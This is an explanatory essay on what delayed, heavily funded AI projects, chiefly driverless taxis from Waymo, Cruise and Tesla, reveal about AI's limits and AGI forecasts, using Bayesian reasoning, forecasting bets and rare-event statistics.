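# What stalled, well-funded AI projects can and cannot show about the limits of AI

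## What a missed target might be evidence of

Companies and governments have funded large artificial intelligence (AI) projects since the 1950s, and many of those projects have missed the dates their sponsors announced. Some were years late, and others never met their targets. Driverless cars are the best-known case. In October 2022, Bloomberg ran a headline saying that self-driving cars were going nowhere, even after $100 billion. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) was similarly pessimistic in Fortune that month. By March 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was selling half a million rides a week in ten American markets, as Levin reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

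When a well-funded AI project stalls, what should a forecaster conclude about the rest of AI? Some journalists in 2022 drew conclusions only about cars. Etherington's TechCrunch column *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen* (2022) limited its claim to self-driving "in our lifetimes" and at an "omnipresent scale". Half a million rides a week is far from omnipresent, so Etherington may yet turn out right. Others concluded that a field that could not make a car drive itself across town after so much spending was in no position to predict machines that think. Whether that follows depends on why self-driving cars were late.

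A stalled project here means a heavily funded effort that missed its announced target by years, or that its owners cut back or closed. Executives announce dates partly to attract investors and engineers, so those dates can be much earlier than the ones they would bet on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long tracked such dates. Brooks (2023) reproduces a chart of the years that industry executives named, in March 2017, for the arrival of driverless cars. Brooks also reviews a set of personal predictions from 2018 each New Year's Day. A missed date should be much less surprising when it came from a press release than when it came from a forecaster who tracks their own accuracy.

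### What counts as general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Authors differ on whether it must also do physical work, and the choice affects which stalled projects matter.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI forecasts that defined AGI as AI that can quickly learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and perform them at roughly human cost or less. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale by 2043. It therefore counted cheap, good robots among ten things that all had to happen. It gave the robots a 60% chance and the invention of the right algorithms another 60%, each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4%.

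Removing robots from that list raises the estimate only to about 0.7%. But if robots turned out to be impossible, the estimate would fall to zero, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together. Someone whose definition of AGI covers only intellectual work could leave their forecast roughly unchanged even if every household-robot company went bankrupt. The broad definition also limits what a success can prove. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that even self-driving vehicles good enough to automate every driving job would not meet it on their own.

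### Five things a stall can reflect

If a driverless car cannot make sense of a street parade because no machine of any design can acquire the common sense needed, then the stall reflects a limit of AI in general. The same limit would apply to programs that might run an office or nurse a patient. This kind of limit is called a capability ceiling, a level of performance that a method, or AI in general, cannot pass however much money, data or computing power its builders add.

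Saying that a project missed its target because the technology has a ceiling is a strong claim. A technology that improves slowly may have no ceiling and just need more time, and observers outside the company may be unable to tell the difference for years. Mathematicians have proved that a few ceilings exist. One result, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is that no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop running. Nobody has proved a similar limit for driving. Hundreds of millions of people drive every day, so some physical systems can do it, but that leaves open whether any known kind of computer can.

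A narrower possibility is a method ceiling, which is a capability ceiling that holds for only one technical approach. Translation programs that ran on hand-written rules stayed mediocre for decades, and programs that learned from millions of example sentences did far better. A method ceiling matters more to the rest of AI when more of the field uses that method. If a forecast of AGI rests entirely on one family of models, a ceiling in that family would seriously weaken the forecast, while a ceiling in hand-written rules would hardly affect it.

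The task may also require unusually high reliability. A self-driving car that mishandles one junction in a thousand is not fit to carry the public, but a program that spoils one letter in a thousand still saves its user a lot of time, because the user can throw the bad letter away. The reliability a task requires depends on how much harm a mistake can do and whether anyone can catch it first.

A missed target may also reflect a physical or data obstacle specific to the task. A household robot needs hands that can feel how hard they are gripping a glass, and there is far less recorded data on touch than there is written text. This obstacle also affects other tasks that depend on touch, such as fruit picking or surgery, but has little bearing on tax advice.

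The last kind of cause is institutional, meaning management, cost, law or demand. The Alphabet division that houses Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. If Alphabet's shareholders lost patience with such losses and closed the taxi service, that would not mean the cars had become worse at driving.

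Real stalls combine these causes. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after several of them had entered active construction zones. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide while it reviewed their performance, as Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The cause is partly institutional, because a regulator made the decision, and partly the strict safety standard that the regulator applied. The cars had also handled construction zones badly, which may or may not point to a deeper problem with the method. A forecaster who attributes the whole episode to any one of these causes will misjudge it.

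Researchers can usually judge why a project missed its target better from later events than from analysis at the time. If a different method succeeds at the same task, the old method was probably at fault. If a rival succeeds with much the same method, the cause was more likely management or money. If AI moves quickly on other tasks while one stays stuck, it becomes hard to argue that AI has reached a general limit. A general limit should cause trouble across many tasks, methods and firms at about the same time, which nobody can observe by watching a single project.

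A project can also stall without any sign of a limit on what AI can do, because of the deployment gap, the distance between a system that can do a task in tests and one that people use for it at scale. In The NESS's *Update on Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a post on a sceptics' site, the writer recalls visiting Google around 2015. The car team had by then switched from counting interventions per mile to counting miles per intervention, an intervention being a moment when the human driver has to take the wheel. Full self-driving by 2020 seemed plausible to the writer, who now estimates that the last 5% of the capability was about as difficult to develop as the first 95%. If that is right, a team that has developed 95% of the capability has done only about half the work, and an honest engineer looking at the test results could easily promise a date that was years too early.

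Part of the gap is commercial, and good engineering alone does not close it. By July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that, "on a limited scale", Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Yet nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drove in California carried no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), which would also be a problem for a taxi firm with human drivers.

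### How far a stall should move a forecast

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of news should change their minds. A forecaster starts with prior odds, which here means how many times more probable it seems that general AI is far off than that it is near. The forecaster then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news would be if general AI were far off than if it were near. The result is the new odds.

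new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = (probability of the stall if general AI is far off) ÷ (probability of the stall if general AI is near)

Suppose that, before the stall, general AI was equally likely to be near or far off, and that the stall had a 90% chance of happening if it is far off and a 60% chance if it is near. The stall is then 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 times as likely if general AI is far off, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the probability of "far off" rises from 50% to 60%.

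A stalled project is evidence that general AI is far off only if such a stall is more likely in a world where it is far off than in one where it is near. People correctly expect many failed AI projects in the first world, but they often don't ask how many to expect in the second. There would probably be many there too, since ambitious engineering runs late in every field, and "near" might still mean ten or fifteen years after the date the project missed.

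Some sceptics were right about cars for reasons that leave the ratio close to one. In 2017 Brooks wrote about edge cases, the odd situations that a car meets only now and then. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who co-wrote the 2043 essay, wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars (cars that need no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions) would not be near commercial use by 2021 because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If strange events on the road make driving slow to automate, they do so whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred. Allyn-Feuer is also very doubtful about AGI by 2043, but the lowest probability in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is the 16% chance that AGI becomes cheap enough to run, which they base on estimates about brains and computer chips.

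The possible causes of a stall affect the ratio by very different amounts. A general limit would push it far above one, so a forecaster who thinks such a limit at all likely has to give the stall some weight. An institutional failure leaves it near one, because managers misjudge costs either way. If a strict reliability standard caused the stall, the effect depends on how many other jobs resemble driving in how much harm a mistake can do. If physical obstacles caused it, the effect depends mostly on the definition of AGI. The forecaster does not know the cause and has to average over the candidates, and that average shifts as facts come in. For example, the stall counts for less if the sponsor turns out to have simply run out of money.

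Anyone who would have taken Waymo's failure as evidence that general AI is far off must also take its success as some evidence that general AI is nearer. If nearly everyone expected Waymo to fail, its success was the more surprising result and should change people's views more than failure would have.

### What heavy funding rules out

Most of the things AI cannot do are poor evidence of its limits, because nobody has seriously tried to make it do them. An unfunded problem is about as likely to remain unsolved if general AI is near as if it is far off. But when companies have spent $100 billion and hired good engineers, lack of effort no longer explains a failure, and the failure can begin to count as evidence that general AI is far off. That is why pessimists rightly cite driverless cars rather than some neglected area of robotics.

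Heavy spending does not rule out the other explanations for a missed target. Investors tend to follow fashion, so a large total can come from many companies using the same method and reaching the same limit. Rival firms also repeat one another's work in secret, so $100 billion spread across dozens of them achieves less than a single project of that size would. A bigger budget does not make regulators or the public more willing to accept crashes. Money does buy test cars and miles, which helps with a shortage of data, but rare events remain just as rare per mile, and they have to happen before anyone can learn from them.

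Larger budgets can even make institutional problems worse. Investors want target dates, and large investors can insist on them, so the best-funded projects may have the least realistic targets. Funding a project also doesn't mean investors expect it to succeed by a given year. An investor who gives a project a one in five chance will still invest if success would return twenty times the stake. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Hong describes the company as increasingly dependent on outside investors and lenders to pay for its growth. If they stopped funding it, the service would shrink for lack of cash, and to outsiders that could look much like the technology had reached its limit.

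## Driverless cars: missed dates and late arrival

Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on what counts as one. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road constantly, as with Tesla's driver-assistance software. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no human within limits set by its operator, such as a mapped part of a city or weather without snow. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, in any conditions, that a competent human driver could manage.

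Every driverless taxi service running in December 2026 is Level 4. Nobody sells Level 5, and John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints. A Level 4 operator can exclude roads that prove too hard, and the service remains Level 4. The existence of such a service therefore proves little, and a forecaster also needs to know how many cities have one, who can use it and on which roads.

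### From desert races to Google

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best went a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford team won. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base, where vehicles had to obey California traffic law while driving among other moving cars. Six finished.

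Driverless cars had gone from covering seven miles to driving through a simulated town in under four years, which made the remaining steps look close. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and secretly started its own project in 2009. Google's founders asked the engineers to drive ten 100-mile California routes without a human taking over, and the team had done so by late 2010. But completing a chosen route once is much easier than running a taxi service, which has to cope with whatever is on the road that day.

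### The dates companies announced

From 2012, executives began to name years.

| Who and when | What they announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless unit in 2022 |
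| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its driverless unit in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and closed after 2024 |

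Musk went further in April 2019 and promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) in 2020.

### A death in Arizona, and the companies that left

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. The employee in the driver's seat was watching a television programme on a phone.

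The investigators mainly blamed that employee's inattention and named Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. The software's handling of the bicycle was also a basic technical failure. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in the company as part of the deal.

Lyft followed in April 2021, selling its driverless unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

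In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the number of competitors and the time and money needed to grow the business.

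Argo and Cruise used broadly the same approach as Waymo, with laser sensors, radar, cameras and detailed maps. Since Waymo later succeeded with that combination, the closures are poor evidence of a limit to the method. They are better evidence about owners' patience. Alphabet and others kept funding Waymo, with about $11 billion between 2020 and 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. But Waymo also had a head start of several years and may have had better software.

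### The service that arrived

Waymo began running cars with no one in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. Growth was slow at first. The company was giving about 10,000 rides a week in August 2023, 100,000 a year later and 250,000 by April 2025.

On 24 February 2026, Waymo added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to its robotaxi service, bringing it to ten metropolitan areas, according to the company's announcement, *Ready to Ride*. The other six (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin) already accounted for more than 400,000 trips a week, according to Liedtke (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).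 By mid-November most reports gave 15, though Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February that the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Ridership had taken eleven months to double to half a million in March, so the target required another doubling in about nine months. California figures suggest Waymo will miss it. The company provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a state record but only 8% above the April peak, as Hubbard calculated from the regulator's data. With California at that level, the rest of the country would have to supply more than 640,000 rides a week, more than the whole service provided in March.

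### How safe the cars are

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 crashes per million miles that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

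Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. They also raise the injury figure, since federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. For Waymo's own crashes, they use the reports that federal rules require it to file, and they count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

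The last correction makes a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage about 74%. The researchers could not adjust for time of day. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the study compares Waymo with current human driving rather than with a sober, attentive person in a new car. The data also include almost no snow.

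This is Waymo's study of its own cars, but the crash reports are public, the method has passed peer review, and outsiders have checked parts of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction of 68% over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). When Waymo had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed its 45 most serious recent crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off, which is a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. Waymo estimated at that point that its cars had 79% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. A year later the figure was 82%, over nearly three times the distance, so the advantage had not shrunk as Waymo moved into more places.

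### Freeways, remote help and empty cars

That safety comparison does not cover freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble of 2026. In one incident, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt at the construction site, and no car hit anything. The state's ban still took effect on 11 November because the cars had kept entering work zones after Waymo tried to correct the problem.

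Waymo had to halt freeway rides in California over safety twice in 2026, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The first halt lasted more than two months, until the end of July. Hubbard found that California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then jumped 24% in September once freeway access had returned. Summer holidays may explain some of the lower summer numbers. Even so, a taxi that avoids freeways is less useful, and Waymo can expect to lose some riders again.

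Earlier faults led to recalls, which companies in the United States must file even when a software update fixes the problem. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because some had run into gates and chains at low speed. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Children getting off a bus and workers behind cones are a tiny share of what a car encounters in a day, but a human driver learns to handle both in a few lessons.

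The cars also still need people. When a Waymo cannot work out what to do, it stops and remote staff help it, for example by telling it which way to go round an obstruction. According to Hubbard, this happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides. The rate was roughly one stop every 200 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the labour grows as the fleet drives more.

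Much of that driving earns nothing. The share of California miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter, while rides fell 3% and total miles grew 18%. Hubbard offers several explanations, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars getting into position for new districts, and disruption after the freeway pause. The first would worry investors most, because it would mean that Waymo can now make driverless cars faster than it can find riders for them.

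Waymo also had fewer minor accidents. It reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting even the slightest contact, down from 291. The rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla started a taxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human supervisor. By December 2026 it had more than 1,300 cars, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. They included the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and was operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on 10 December. Tesla reported a total of 10 million autonomous miles but did not say whether that included supervised miles. It had reported its first million unsupervised miles in early September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi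 has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by December, it would have needed to average about 700,000 a week from then on, a quarter more than in its best week up to late October.

*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's best week came to 558,000 miles across all its cities, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter. Musk was celebrating a chart for Austin alone, where Tesla's 438,000 miles in mid-October beat Waymo's spring average of 406,000. Tesla is growing quickly, and its cars rely on cameras while Waymo's also use laser sensors and radar, so Tesla's success would show that more than one method can work. Tesla still has far fewer than the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020.

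In China, Baidu is the largest operator. Its Apollo Go service passed 250,000 fully driverless rides in a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had been giving six months earlier. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, was then running just under a thousand cars and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide, also Chinese, began driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. These firms work under different regulators and in different traffic, which makes it hard to argue that Waymo's result was due only to Arizona's wide roads or Alphabet's money.

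### Paul Christiano's bet

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had no car company to promote, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets because others disagreed with him. That April he gave the outcome a 60% chance. Most people he asked in technology companies and universities thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought the idea was crazy. By 2018 his own estimate had fallen below 50%.

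He lost, because in July 2023 only Phoenix clearly counted. San Francisco was close, but Waymo was still choosing riders there from a waiting list. Cruise was running cars in several cities but limited hours and access, and it lost its California permit three months later.

Christiano concluded that he should have said 30% or 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The loss alone cannot show whether he was right. A forecast of 10% gave a 90% chance to what happened, and a forecast of 30% gave it 70%, so the result favours 10% over 30% by only about 1.3 to 1. It favours 10% over Christiano's original 60% by 2.25 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

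In 2023 Christiano gave a new median forecast, a date he thought as likely to be too early as too late. He expected that in about two and a half years, around the end of January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. He was also willing to bet at even odds on July 2028.

How late the first forecast was, and how good the second was, depends on the wording. The four cities that Waymo added in February 2026 were open only to people it had invited, so they should not count by the standard that ruled out San Francisco in 2023. One of them, Orlando, is also too small to be among the 50 largest cities, although its metropolitan area is among the 50 largest. If invitation-only cities count but Orlando does not, the total was nine, or ten if San Jose counts separately from San Francisco. By September, San Diego and Denver had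 brought the total to at least ten either way. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app on 14 October. With the original six, that makes nine areas open to everyone, and there would be ten if just one of the other cities had dropped its invitations by then.

| What counts | When it came true | How long after July 2023 |
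|---|---|---|
| Ten metropolitan areas, invited riders included | 24 February 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| Ten of the 50 largest cities, one per area, invited riders included | By 2 September 2026 | At most 3 years 1 month |
| Ten metropolitan areas open to anyone | Probably by 14 October 2026 | About 3 years 2 months |
| Ten cities where the service could cover most commutes | Probably not yet | More than 3 years 4 months |

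The last row comes from some of Christiano's bets, which set a higher bar. The share of days on which the weather let the cars run, multiplied by the share of commutes that started and ended inside the service area, had to exceed 50%. A service that runs on 95% of days and reaches half of all commutes scores 47.5% and fails. Christiano's 2023 median for this version was about a year later, around January 2027.

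On the loosest wording, driverless cars took nine years and ten months from April 2016 to reach ten cities, about a third longer than the seven years and three months Christiano had allowed. The 2023 forecast missed by less than a month on the same wording, and by eight or nine months if the service had to be open to everyone. The sceptics he bet against were right about July 2023, but the cars reached ten cities within three years of that date, so it was wrong to conclude from the lost bet that they were decades away.

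### What was late, and by how much

The technology came closest to arriving on time. Driverless cars were carrying the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date and in the year by which many companies had promised driverless service. However, suburban Phoenix has wide streets and very little rain. Waymo began paid driverless rides in San Francisco, where driving is much harder, in August 2023.

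The rollout was about five years late. Companies had talked of service across major cities by around 2021, and Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in 2026. Waymo took more than five years to expand from one area to six, then added nine more within about ten months. The later cities should not have come so much faster if each had been a new research problem. Companies were waiting partly for software that could carry over from one city to the next, and partly for permits, depots and cars. Christiano also blamed the pandemic, which badly hurt ride-hailing.

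By share of trips, driverless cars remain far from what was promised. Lyft alone gave about 19 million rides a week in late 2025, nearly forty times Waymo's weekly total the following March. Zimmer's forecast that most of Lyft's rides would be driverless by 2021 is more than five years overdue.

Driverless taxis are not yet profitable. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a larger, loss-making division, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss comes from buying cars for new cities, which would be normal for a growing company, and how much comes from rides that cost more than passengers pay.

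## Rare events: why the last part of driving took so long

Permits, depots and money explain some of the delay in driverless cars, and rare events explain much of the rest. A car that can handle every situation it has met so far will still meet new ones. How long it takes to make these new situations ten times rarer depends on how much of driving consists of unusual situations. Any system that learns from examples has this problem, including programs that read medical images and have seen only a few cases of a rare disease.

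### How fast surprises become rarer

Suppose a company sorts everything its cars meet into types, such as a red light, a cyclist or a sofa lying in the road, and ranks the types from most to least common. Suppose also that the frequency of a type falls as a power of its rank, as it roughly does for the words in a long book:

frequency of the type at rank j = c × j^−a

The constant c makes the frequencies add up to 1. The number a, which must be greater than 1, sets how quickly the frequencies fall. When a is close to 1, rare types account for a large share of driving, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

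After n miles, the cars have almost certainly met every type that turns up much more often than once in n miles, and have probably missed most types much rarer than that. The boundary lies where the frequency equals 1/n, which the formula puts at a rank proportional to n^(1/a). All the types beyond rank j together account for a share of driving proportional to j^−(a−1). Combining these two facts gives the share of driving that consists of types the cars have never met, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

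unseen share ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a)

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives the exact version and credits it to the mathematician Samuel Karlin. If a is 2, the unseen share is inversely proportional to the square root of the miles driven, so cutting surprises to a tenth takes 100 times the miles. If a is 1.5, it is inversely proportional to the cube root, and the same cut takes 1,000 times the miles.

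| Value of a | Miles needed for ten times fewer surprises | Share of known types that the cars have met only once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 32 times as many | 33% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as many | 67% |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 times as many | 83% |

A company can use the last column to estimate a from its own records. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the share of known types seen exactly once approaches 1/a as the sample grows. If two-thirds of the odd situations on a company's list have been recorded only once, the company still has many more to find.

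A company that doubles its miles every year takes between six and seven years to drive 100 times as many, and ten years to drive 1,000 times as many. Waymo could therefore have been years late without reaching any limit of its technology. Even if a demonstration drive around one town looked nearly perfect, ordinary growth in mileage would take most of a decade to produce a car ten times less likely to encounter an unfamiliar situation.

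However, the formula counts situations the cars have never encountered, and a car may handle many of those correctly. Most drivers have never seen a sofa in the road, but they would steer round one. The better a system applies what it knows to unfamiliar cases, the less rare situations matter. People learn to drive in under 100 hours of practice, so they must be relying heavily on what they already know about the world.

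### Estimating what has not happened yet

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the share of future observations that will be of types not yet seen. They divided the number of observations whose type had appeared exactly once by the total number of observations.

The latest observation in the log was a surprise if its type appears nowhere else. Each observation was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was a surprise equals the share of observations whose type appears only once. The next observation should be about as likely to be a surprise.

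For example, if a log of 10,000 encounters contains 200 types that appeared only once, about 2% of future encounters will be of a new type. If a is 2, then after a million encounters the number of types seen only once will have grown tenfold, to about 2,000, but the share of future encounters that are of a new type will have fallen tenfold, to 0.2%. Someone who judged progress by the number of odd incidents could easily conclude that the car was getting worse.

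The estimate assumes that observations are independent and that conditions stay the same, and neither is quite true of roads. Driving logs from Phoenix don't help much in predicting what a car will encounter in Denver in January, and a company that moves into a new city again faces some of the kinds of surprises it had already dealt with elsewhere.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same estimate to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect that a model, before any further training to correct it, will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Birthdays are an extreme case because they follow no pattern, so knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. Driving has far more structure. A language model can also answer that it does not know, while a moving car often has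 no equivalent option.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Even a car that handles every rare event correctly would need a great many miles to prove it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, calculated how many. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, a company needs enough deathless miles that a car exactly as deadly as they are would have had only a 5% chance of managing it:

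(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

If human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

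These figures show that a car can be safe enough years before its maker can demonstrate it. They apply to a flawless car as much as to a bad one, so they are not evidence that driverless cars are hard to build. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that a car was safe enough before its public release.

Injuries are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million injury-free miles. Waymo's safety case rests mainly on injuries and airbag crashes. Its total of 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 was still just short of the RAND figure for deaths. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, so the total doesn't measure a single driver, and some early miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

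### Why fixing one failure at a time is slow

The obvious way to improve a driverless car is to drive it until it fails, fix the fault and repeat. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of rare events could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way.

Suppose a car has one dangerous failure every million miles. If ten equally common types of situation cause its failures, each type turns up once in 10 million miles. Driving 50 million miles will reveal practically all of them, and fixing them will remove nearly all the danger. Now suppose a second car fails just as often, but from 100,000 equally common types of situation. Each type turns up once in 100 billion miles, so the same 50 million miles will reveal only about 50 of them, and fixing all 50 will cut the failure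 rate by only 0.05%. The two cars would have about the same number of incidents in their first month, but repairs would make only the first one safe.

Koopman returned to the problem in 2026, when Waymo's recalls had put it in the news. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman writes that many hard cases are made up of things a car has seen thousands of times, such as stop signs, poles and pedestrians. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a pole, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The number of such combinations is practically endless.

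Koopman adds that training a car on a known failure does not always fix it, citing a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman expects cars to need at least another decade to handle enough of these cases on their own, "If it can be done at all." Meanwhile, the industry has given the hardest cases to remote staff. This works only if the car can detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations least covered by their training.

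Waymo's record suggests that the heavy tail of rare events limits how far one method can go. Its cars injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers did, using remote helpers, better software and limits on where they could go. If Koopman is right about the decade, companies can run a safe driverless taxi service for years without solving the problem of rare events, provided they can afford the helpers.

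Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events, rather than the shape of the tail, in an environment where weather, roads and other people's behaviour vary in a huge number of ways at once. A neural network learns by adjusting its settings in a direction averaged over a batch of examples. If only one example in a million comes from a dangerous moment and the rest teach it nothing about danger, noise drowns out the useful signal. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of that average, a measure of its noise, is then at least a million times what it would be if the training used only the dangerous moments.

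Learning from rare events gets harder as a car gets safer, because it encounters fewer dangerous moments. According to Liu and Feng, techniques for training on lopsided data can usually handle up to about 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

### Simulation and shared miles

Simulation helps because a programmer can make rare events common. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in 10,000 miles. A simulator can stage this in every mile, and engineers can count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. For that danger, a simulated mile tests the car as much as 10,000 real ones. Liu and Feng use a related method in training, where the network learns only from the critical moments.

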